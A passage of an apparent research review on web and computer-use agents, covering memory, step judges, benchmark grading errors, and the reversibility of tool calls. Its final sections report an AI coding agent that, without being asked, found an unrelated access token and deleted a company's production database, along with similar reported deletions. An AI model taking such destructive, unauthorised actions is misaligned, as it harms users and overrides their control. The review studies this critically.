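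| What the agent keeps | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full context, untrained | 34.22% | 45.35% |
| Reasoning history | 28.35% | 44.57% |
| Overwrite memory | 32.76% | 46.77% |
| AMBER | 36.85% | 48.82% |

AMBER's lead over overwrite memory was about four points with the smaller model and two with the larger one. It also solved more tasks in all five runs; with the smaller model, the rates were 20.5% for AMBER and 15.7% for overwrite memory. Surprisingly, the untrained agent with full context beat trained overwrite memory at 9B, but its input had grown to about 90,000 tokens by step 30, compared with 7,400 for AMBER.

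The run records show that overwriting hurts because the memory loses information the agent still needs. When the site rejected an invalid action, the overwritten memory still mentioned the error in only 25.6% of cases two steps later, and in 0.8% five steps later. The agent with overwrite memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER. In one example, the agent had to list the reviewers who praised a product's fingerprint resistance. It noted the first reviewer, then dropped her name when it added the second.

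These failures are avoidable. When Savadikar and colleagues gave the overwrite agent better examples of how to write its memory, its score rose to 35.59%, close to AMBER's. So append-only notes seem mainly to make remembering easier to learn. Both kinds of memory can hold only what the agent has seen.

### How much of the literature deals with these problems

Zhang's survey gives a rough idea of how common such work is. Of 42 papers, he counted 10 that address partial observability and 19 that address limited replay, the problem that a researcher often can't return to the same state to try another action. Fifteen of the 42 deal with reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where hidden state is less of an issue. Even if all 10 papers on partial observability were among the other 27, they would be only 37% of that group.

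The audit counts a paper if its method is meant to address the problem, whether or not it succeeds. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the shares may not hold for the whole field. Two researchers coded the papers independently and agreed on 88.5% of the labels. The audit has six categories, and none is for irreversible actions.

### Exploring inside sandboxes

ALFWorld and WebShop can't fill that gap. GACA's 1.5B model trained on ALFWorld for 300 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight runs per task, for a total of 38,400 runs. This is practical because the program can restart the simulated house each time. In WebShop, buying the wrong product lowers the score for that run, but nobody loses money and the shop resets before the next run. A wrong purchase is therefore about as bad as running out of steps, so an agent has little reason to learn when to stop and check.

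Success in WebShop may not be a good measure of general shopping ability. In Chakrabarti and Indurthi's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25.3% of the WebShop tasks without any training on them, while RELACE brought a 1.5B model to 79.43%. The small model is unlikely to be better at shopping in general, and it has probably learned how this particular shop and its grader work.

Training on realistic software is possible but more laborious. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on six desktop programs, including LibreOffice, the email program Thunderbird and Celestia. The agent first explored each program freely. A language model then wrote practice tasks from records of this exploration and adjusted their difficulty to the agent's performance. Success rates on the target programs rose by 3 to 29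 percentage points.

The researchers could allow unrestricted exploration because they could create and delete the environments in batches. Their agent didn't have to recognise a dangerous button, since any damage would disappear with the environment. The method used GRPO's uniform credit, so the results don't show whether GiGPO or its successors would help on a desktop.

Website sandboxes must isolate the server as well as the browser, and running many copies of a site can be difficult. Savadikar and colleagues left out WebArena's GitLab site because it became unstable when they started many copies at once.

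For tasks that only involve reading, an agent can train on stored pages and then move to the live web. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) does this with research agents that answer difficult questions. The agent cites the earlier steps it considers important, and training adjusts those steps' credit according to whether successful or failed runs cited similar ones. It trained with a static browser but used live search in two of the tests, where it beat the strongest baselines by 4.9 and 4.7 points. This is encouraging for searching and reading, but a wrong search changes nothing on the server, so the tests provide little evidence about sending, deleting or paying.

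Sandboxes also differ from the conditions in which agents are used. Xue and colleagues found that software updates, a change of operating system or a different screen resolution could cut an agent's success rate by up to 51% in relative terms. Training in a sandbox may also make agents less cautious. Pressing an unfamiliar button there is a harmless way to find out what it does, and a success-or-failure reward encourages the habit if it saves steps. Researchers could discourage it by comparing the sandbox's data before and after each run and subtracting a penalty from the reward for lasting changes that the user didn't want. Xue and colleagues' automatic grader already compares the initial and final states, but it does so to decide whether the agent completed the task.

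## Tests of step-level judges

The training methods above compute step-level credit from groups of finished runs, but a process reward model can score an action before the agent takes it. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, built one for web agents because an agent booking non-refundable flights can't try several bookings and keep only the best.

### Scoring actions against a checklist

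Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd, a language model with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters, to judge web actions. They had people write instructions for real websites and demonstrate how to carry them out. For each step, they used language models to propose other actions, applied simple rules to remove some that might also have worked, and treated the rest as rejected. This produced about 40,000 comparisons between a demonstrated action and a rejected one.

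GPT-4o also turned each instruction and demonstration into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. The checklists are coarse so that they fit different ways of reaching the goal. For example, setting two particular filters becomes a single "filtering" item.

Given a new task, Web-Shepherd writes its own checklist. For an action $a$ proposed on page $o$, it writes a short comment and then marks each of the $L$ items "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities it assigns to these labels:

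$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

If two of four items are clearly complete and a third is in progress, the score is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$.

To test such judges, Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench from recorded pages. At each step, the judge scores the demonstrated action and four rejected ones. The table shows how often each judge ranked the demonstrated action first at every step of a task. All the judges received text-only input and a reference checklist.

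| Judge | WebArena | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new websites | Mind2Web, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 5.0% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 60.0% | 55.0% | 43.6% | 47.1% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 85.0% | 57.5% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Web-Shepherd's lead is large, but the WebArena test is small. Its scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 tasks. With 69 labelled steps in total, each task would average only three or four. Web-Shepherd's ranking scores are consistent with about three mistakes in the 69 steps, or roughly 96% accuracy per step. If mistakes were independent, a judge this accurate would get every step of a 30-step booking right only about 26% of the time.

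Kim and colleagues also used the judges to guide agents on 165 tasks on WebArena's self-hosted sites. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and executed the one the judge scored highest. GPT-4o-mini solved 39 tasks without a judge and 57 with Web-Shepherd 8B. When it judged its own proposals, it solved 40 with a checklist but only 26 without one, so a poor judge can reduce the number of solved tasks. GPT-4o solved 52 tasks without a judge and 65 with Web-Shepherd, although the number of GitLab tasks it solved fell from 18 to 15 out of 32.

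The Web-Shepherd paper estimates that its model costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. This estimate covers the hardware that runs the model, but not collecting demonstrations or training. The running cost matters because a judge has to score several actions at every step. The paper estimates that running GPT-4o tree search on all 812 WebArena tasks costs about $14,000.

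Web-Shepherd's common mistakes partly reflect delayed reward and hidden state. It sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information one step later. It also failed to account for the effects of earlier actions, which led agents to repeat them. Some of its checklists included impossible items, such as using a filter that the website didn't have.

### Writing reasons before a verdict

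Checklist-based judges can reward actions that only appear to make progress. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GitLab task in which an agent had to find the merge request (a proposed code change) behind a broken link and reply to its author. The proposed actions included using the search box and opening an arbitrary merge request from the list. Web-Shepherd ranked the second higher because opening any merge request seemed to satisfy the checklist item about reviewing one.

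The judge WebArbiter compares two actions at a time. It reads the instruction, the page's accessibility tree, the earlier actions and the agent's stated reasons. It writes criteria for that decision, compares the two actions against them and picks the better one. When the agent proposes five actions, WebArbiter runs a knockout tournament.

Zhang and colleagues trained WebArbiter on about 30,000 of the comparisons collected for Web-Shepherd. OpenAI's o3 wrote reasoned judgements for 10,000 of them, and WebArbiter learned to imitate these. They trained it on the rest with GRPO, using a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. Each verdict is rewarded immediately, which avoids the long delay that makes GRPO's credit assignment so crude for agents, but the reward is only as accurate as the label.

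Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, WebPRMBench, has 1,150 steps from four sources. The table shows how often a judge preferred the labelled action to all four alternatives.

| Judge | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
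| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

WebArbiter's average is 9.1 points above GPT-5's, but most of that lead comes from Mind2Web, the source of its training data. On the other three benchmarks, it leads by about three points on average, and by just two steps on AssistantBench. This result is still impressive for a much cheaper model, but it doesn't show that WebArbiter is generally a better judge than GPT-5.

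The ablations also show that a judge can agree more closely with the labels on familiar data without judging better on other sites. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and used only reinforcement learning, the score on the familiar data, Mind2Web, rose from 39.2% to 86.0%, while the score on WebArena fell from 42.8% to 35.8%.

Agents guided by WebArbiter had an average success rate across WebArena's sites of 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 47.0% with GPT-4o. With Web-Shepherd as the judge, the rates were 34.3% and 40.7%, but Zhang and colleagues copied these from the earlier tests. The percentages also fit 165 tasks for the copied scores and 155 for the new ones, so the two judges don't seem to have been tested on the same set of tasks. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the judge is fairer because Zhang and colleagues ran that test themselves. By my calculation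 from the site percentages, the GPT-4o-mini agent solved 63 tasks with WebArbiter as the judge and 38 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The GPT-4o agent solved 72 and 50, respectively.

WebArbiter makes mistakes that a longer explanation doesn't prevent. In one case, the agent could click a to-do list or hover over it. WebArbiter preferred hovering because it seemed safer, but hovering did nothing. In another case, the agent said it would click "Set status" but gave the number of a different element. WebArbiter described the element as correct, apparently because the stated reason fitted the task. On a checkout page, a judge with the same weakness could approve a click on "Pay" that the agent describes as opening the itinerary panel.

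### What the labels measure

The labels record which action a person or a successful run took. A benchmark built on them measures how often the judge ranks the labelled action $a^+$ above a rejected action $a^-$. An agent needs to know whether

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a^+) > Q^{\pi}(h,a^-)$$

and, when an action is irreversible, by how much. The two can differ because an expert may take a fast route that a weaker agent can't finish.

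The choice of runs also affects the labels. For the positive examples in WebPRMBench, Zhang and colleagues started from the shortest successful runs, and reviewers removed any remaining detours. In a successful flight booking, for example, the date in the cart was right when the agent paid. Opening the itinerary panel to check the date would therefore look like a detour, and the labelled action at checkout would be to pay. The positive examples exclude failed bookings in which the panel would have shown a wrong date.

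Suppose Web-Shepherd's checklist for the flight has four items: find flights, choose one, enter the passenger's details and complete the booking. At checkout, the first three appear complete. For the action "pay", the judge might assign the last item a probability of 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "In Progress". For "open the itinerary panel", it might assign 0.6 to "In Progress" and 0.4 to "No". The values below use the probabilities from the earlier booking example, where checking has a 2% risk of failure and lets the agent repair a wrong cart 90% of the time.

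| Action at checkout | Checklist score | Value given the history | Value if the month is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.975 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Open the panel, then pay | 0.825 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Paying looks like more progress, but if the month is wrong and the budget covers only one ticket, the agent can't then buy the right one. Adding "confirm the travel dates" to the checklist would help, provided the judge didn't mark that item complete just because the page looked normal.

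Step accuracy also gives every disagreement the same weight. A judge that picks the best action on 29 of 30 steps but pays without checking lowers the expected reward by 0.16, or by 1.16 if a wrong booking scores −5. A judge that picks a harmless scroll on six of the 30 steps has much lower step accuracy but only wastes six steps. A better benchmark would return to the same state, let the agent continue many times from each action, and weight each of the judge's mistakes by the difference in average reward.

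### Estimating values by continuing the run

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) came closer to this kind of label in *Represented but Not Used*. They asked whether an agent that picks a worse action lacks information about the action's value or has that information and doesn't use it. They tested three language models in two simulators, where they could continue from the same point as often as they needed.

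In the first task, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid. It could see only the four neighbouring squares but kept a record of what it had already seen. The value of a move was the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal, counting unseen squares as free. In WebShop, the researchers estimated $Q^{\pi}$ directly by letting the model continue 40 times after each of two or three possible product clicks and averaging the final rewards.

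They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict which action had the higher value. The probe used only activity from before the model began its answer. The table compares the probe's choice with the model's.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
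| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In 34% to 58% of the grid states and 40% to 44% of the WebShop states, the model took a worse action even though the probe could identify the better one. In WebShop, the models chose the better product only about half the time, partly because Luo and colleagues selected states in which the model sometimes clicked a different product when sampled repeatedly. These are close decisions, so the rates probably don't apply to every click.

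The WebShop labels are also noisy. With 40 continuations per action, the standard error of the difference between two actions' average rewards can reach 0.11. The researchers kept every pair whose averages differed at all, so some of the actions labeled worse may have been just as good.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, since the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers. To test whether the model uses it, they changed the model's internal activity. Pushing that activity in the direction the probe read from had little consistent effect on the model's choices. Changes learned from natural differences between high-value and low-value actions worked better, raising the success rate on the grid from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and the average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B. The other four combinations of model and environment improved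 by smaller amounts.

This suggests that some bad steps happen because the agent makes poor use of information it already has. A probe might then be a judge that takes little compute, though only for someone with access to the model's internals.

### Recording what each action did

Another way to study steps is to build websites that record their own state. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted sites. The agent clicks and types as usual, and a program beneath the interface translates these inputs into meaningful actions such as "open this product" or "reply to this message". The program also records which facts about each item the agent has been shown.

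Each WebStep task has exactly one correct item, and many have decoys that look the same as it in a list and differ only on their detail pages. WebStep can therefore measure finding the right item separately from finishing the task. A run passes the exploration test if the last item the agent opened before its first final action was the correct one. The execution rate is the success rate among runs that pass.

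| Agent | Final success | Exploration | Execution | Relevant facts seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude CUA (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

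The first three agents have similar success rates but somewhat different weaknesses. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was less likely to finish the task afterwards. For all three, finding the right item was the larger problem. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success (how often they found the right item), while the others lost 26% to 49%.

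Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of the same task and identified the last state they shared. In some failed runs, the agent took its final action too early. The steps it skipped were mostly opening items and moving between pages, which would have revealed more of the hidden state. In others, the agent kept going when it could have finished. In Luo and colleagues' WebShop tests, Qwen2.5-32B had a similar problem and bought a product in only 52% of runs, compared with 76% for the smaller Qwen model.

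The agent may lose the task after the point where two runs separate. In the failed run, it may have opened the wrong product, gone back and made its decisive mistake ten steps later. Because the sites are deterministic, the researchers could test this by restarting the agent just after the separation and measuring how often it still succeeded.

WebStep's records are exact only because the researchers wrote the sites, so an outside researcher couldn't get the same records from a live airline website. Chung and colleagues also ended every task at what they call a non-critical point, so the results don't show how agents behave before a step such as a non-refundable payment.

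### Errors and omissions in the final grade

Benchmarks for long desktop tasks often give partial credit instead of recording only success or failure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks with an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The grader compares the final state with all the checkpoints, regardless of the order in which the agent completed them. Model-based judges contribute 11.5% of the total score, mostly for judgments such as whether an email suits its context, and programs check the rest.

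If task $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two averages as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

An agent's partial score can be much higher than its binary score. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a partial score of 48.4% and a binary score of 18.5% for its smaller agent, and 53.3% and 21.2% for its larger one. The smaller agent therefore earned about 37% of the available credit on the tasks it failed, and the larger one about 41%.

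Neither score is clearly better. The binary score is the same for an agent that misses one checkpoint as for an agent that does nothing. The partial score can drop only slightly for a wrong payment. If a booking had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent got only the travel date wrong, it would score 96%, although the user couldn't use the ticket.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* uses an 82-task offline subset, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks from an earlier release. *LongHorizon-Harness* also ran its model-based evaluator and simulated user on the same model configuration as the agent, so the evaluator may overlook the same mistakes the agent does.

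Final grades are often wrong even when programs compute them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. The grader had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

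| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one search engine returned an error and another required human verification. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. For example, finding no errors in the WorkArena sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

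Dong and colleagues needed a lot of human judgement to reach their verdicts. Two language models labelled each of the 150 runs, and their labels differed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74. People reviewed all 74 and 30 of the others. These differences are a reason to be cautious about using a single model to find the step at which a run failed.

Successful runs wrongly recorded as failures can noticeably distort a score. If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, a reported success rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%, ignoring errors in the other direction. These errors also harm training. In the earlier GRPO group with two recorded successes out of eight, every step of a correct run that the grader rejected would receive an advantage of −0.58.

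The opposite error, passing a run that should fail, is more worrying for irreversible actions. Dong and colleagues' audit can't estimate how common it is because it included only failed runs. Suppose the agent books the wrong flight, notices the date on the receipt and then books the right one. A grader that checks for a booking with the right date would pass the run, although the user has paid for two tickets. Comparing all bookings and payments before and after the run would reveal the extra ticket.

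Even a complete comparison of the final state can miss harm outside the system. If the agent emails a passport number to the wrong hotel and then deletes the message from the sent folder, the mailbox may look the same as before. The grader would need a log of everything sent from the machine, and someone would have to decide which of it the user wanted to send.

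## Tool audits and incident reports

A final grade can reveal lasting damage only after the agent has caused it. To prevent the damage, the agent or the software around it has to determine before each call whether anyone could undo the result. Waghmare and Sufi tried to determine this in advance for tools agents already use, then tested some of their answers.

### Five classes of tool call

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. Each tool has a class from R0 to R4, which describes a call that works as requested. The examples below are tools for Git, which records successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program.

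| Class | Meaning | Example | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Show the changes selected for the next Git commit | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Make a Git commit | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | 18 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
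| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deselect the changes for the next Git commit | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Run a command that changes database rows | 115 | Never act alone |

R1 requires the three conditions for exact restoration given earlier: a full record of the old state, the authority to restore it, and no effect on outsiders.

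About 62% of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. These figures don't show how often agents take irreversible actions, since an agent may call a search tool a hundred times for every payment. Each tool's class is based on its broadest possible effect unless a rule covers a narrower use, so R4 includes some tools that are mostly harmless.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance, and the only completed review of them is weak. Sufi did the review, rating 148 tools, but for 139 of them Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi say these results are neither independent agreement nor an estimate of accuracy.

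The match rate of 51% would be higher for the whole registry, because the review included every R1 and R2 tool, where most ratings differed, but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where most agreed. Weighting each class by its size gives roughly 74%. The disagreement about R1 is still a serious problem, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first, and Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to classes that require approval. Some ratings differed because the definitions were unclear, for example about whether a change that automatically notifies other people still counts as restorable.

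MCP servers can also describe their own tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 363 of the classes matched the registry's labels. No combination of hints translates to R2, so a refundable booking would be put in another class. An agent following the hints could have used 14 of the tools labeled R4 without asking. Since the registry labels are only drafts, some of those hints may be right.

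### Undoing an action after someone else has worked

The recovery experiments are better evidence than the labels because Waghmare and Sufi carried out the actions and checked what was recovered. They used small files and databases made for the experiments, which they could recreate for each test.

In the file tests, the program saved a copy before the agent's edit. Restoring that copy erased any later edits. A more cautious method restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. A third method, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit. The table includes similar tests with Git and SQLite.

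| Agent's action | What happened next | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Someone edited another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | The later edit disappeared |
| Edit a file | Someone edited another paragraph | Three-way merge | Only the agent's edit disappeared |
| Edit a file | Someone edited the same line | Three-way merge | The file stayed as it was |
| Make a Git commit | Nothing | Undo the last commit | The earlier state returned |
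| Make a Git commit | A colleague made another commit | Undo the last commit | The colleague's commit was gone from the branch and the agent's remained |
| Create a table | Someone added a row | Delete the table | The row disappeared |
| Change a database row | Someone changed another row | Write back the old value | The agent's change disappeared and the other remained |
| Change a database row | Someone changed the same row | Write back the old value only if the row is unchanged | The later value remained |

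Deleting the table returned the database to the state it had before the agent acted, even though someone had lost a row. A grader that compared the two states would record a perfect recovery. Comparing data before and after a run is a reasonable way to detect harm in a sandbox with one agent, but on a shared system the grader also needs a record of who made each change.

When two people had edited the same line or row, the safer methods avoided this loss by leaving the agent's mistake in place for someone to sort out. An agent working alone may therefore be able to undo an action soon after taking it but need a person's help later.

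The tests also contradict some of the labels. A Git commit is in R1 because a standard command undoes it, but when the commit completed a merge of two branches, that command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. Changing a database row is in R4, yet the agent's change could be undone in every test where the program had saved the old value and nobody else had changed the row. A fixed label for each tool is therefore too crude. Waghmare and Sufi allow a lower class when a program confirms before the call that it has saved the earlier state. In their file tests, the edit didn't go ahead if saving failed.

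Browser drafts were just as variable. If a page saved text in the browser after every keystroke, the text survived closing the tab in all three browsers tested. If the page saved only the first edit, opening its address again brought back only that earlier text. If it saved nothing, the form was empty. Reopening the closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The Safari tests used a different set-up, so the browser may not explain the difference. An agent that closes a tab usually can't tell from a screenshot which of these cases applies.

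Waghmare and Sufi chose tests likely to expose problems, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how common they are. In every test, the second writer finished before the undo began, and no test involved outsiders who had seen the change.

### Two simpler schemes

Zhai and colleagues classify each tool without considering who else uses the system. Their four classes are the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described earlier, plus actions that change nothing. They give creating a file as an example of a reversible action, since deleting it is the exact inverse. The table experiment shows that the inverse stops being exact once someone else has added something.

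Zhai and colleagues use the classes mainly to decide how far to go back when a user changes the instructions. The program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to the point just before it. It then reverses or compensates for the later actions where it can, and makes a new plan. They prove that this is the optimal place to return to if the agent has to discard everything after it. But some of that work may still be useful. If the agent booked a hotel and then a flight, and the user wants a different hotel in the same city, the program would cancel the flight too.

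They tested the rule on three simulated tasks, such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. The rule wasted 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and a language-model judge scored the results about equally (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). Much of this difference comes from the set-up, because the new instruction always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and always contradicted it, leaving at most one action to take back. The rule also used more tokens than starting again, about 137,000 compared with 117,000. Saving completed work doesn't guarantee a better result, since with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the rule scored 2.07 and ignoring the new instruction scored 2.08.

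Yang and colleagues apply similar classes to clicks and keystrokes. Their program, TaskVM, lets the user specify which values should change and which should stay the same. If the user asks to go back, TaskVM uses its log of earlier actions to work out a series of clicks, and it marks any effects it can't reverse or compensate for. A separate model call uses new screenshots to check whether the task is complete and the protected values are unchanged.

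TaskVM met all the requirements on 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary computer-use agents, and took more than twice as long as either. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required this. The other two agents, which had no restore command, failed to do so in all of their trials (three and five respectively), so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of having the command.

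The 37 participants in a study rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with a chat interface. Eleven used TaskVM's rollback, and two went back in the chat version. However, the agent's actions were prerecorded, so the study measured how people felt about recovery and whether they tried it. TaskVM also works only with what a person could see on the screen. In the flight booking, TaskVM could protect the travel date only if someone opened the panel that showed it.

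### How one call deleted PocketOS's database

A real deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows how little an agent may know about a tool it is about to use. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

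The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the cloud provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, the live one with customers' data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

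The agent didn't know what the token allowed. Crane's team had created it to add and remove web domains, and a token's text doesn't show its permissions. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level available. Crane says PocketOS didn't know the token could delete volumes. A narrower token might not have helped, because even Railway's project-level tokens could do anything within one environment, as The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out. A token for changing production domains could therefore still delete production data.

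The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This account fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what caused them, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

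Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on details that the request didn't show. Volumes deleted from Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but requests sent directly by a program deleted them immediately. Crane adds that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. A backup that the same action can delete doesn't satisfy Waghmare and Sufi's first condition, even if it is complete and up to date.

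One call was enough because Railway's system checked only that the token was valid. The remaining safeguards were written instructions not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked, and safety rules that Crane says PocketOS had added. Crane now wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. Typing the volume's name, one of his suggestions, wouldn't meet that standard because an agent can do it. Approval by text message or email would, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

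The agent could have found out some of this by reading Railway's documentation, which covered the backups, or by asking Crane before deleting anything. As with paying for a flight without opening the itinerary panel, the agent lacked important information but had an easy way to look for it. A habit of checking before deleting might have supplied that information, but better memory or credit assignment within the run wouldn't have.

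### What PocketOS got back

Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because they date from different days. In his first post, on 25 April, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and that all later reservations were missing. After more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything else.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane posted within about two days that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave the same time. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

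The Indian Express's *'No warning, no confirmation'* nevertheless reported on 28 April that significant gaps remained, and Techzine wrote on 1 May that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months. Both articles closely follow Crane's first account and don't mention his later one. The later statements are more credible, since Crane and Railway had been in open dispute and now agreed. But the claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, while Crane is quoted as saying only that the data was back.

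The deletion was thus irreversible for the agent and for Crane but not for Railway's staff, so the data loss is R3 rather than R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme. But recovering the database couldn't undo the disruption. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

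Meanwhile, PocketOS had resumed work using the old backup. Railway's account doesn't explain how the recovered database was combined with the records PocketOS had since rebuilt. Replacing those records with Friday's database would have erased that work, just as restoring a saved copy erased newer work in the file tests.

Railway has since changed the direct route so that deleted volumes and their backups stay recoverable for 48 hours. This makes the same request from the same agent much easier to undo, without requiring changes to the model or its instructions. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within that time. Crane says he contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might take weeks to notice that a rarely opened archive is gone.

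### What incidents can and cannot show

Other reports describe similar losses, but with less evidence. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Crane's post also mentions a Cursor user who reportedly lost a dissertation and other personal files after asking for help finding duplicate articles. Without logs or statements from the other parties, it's hard to tell what the agents did or whether anyone later recovered the data.

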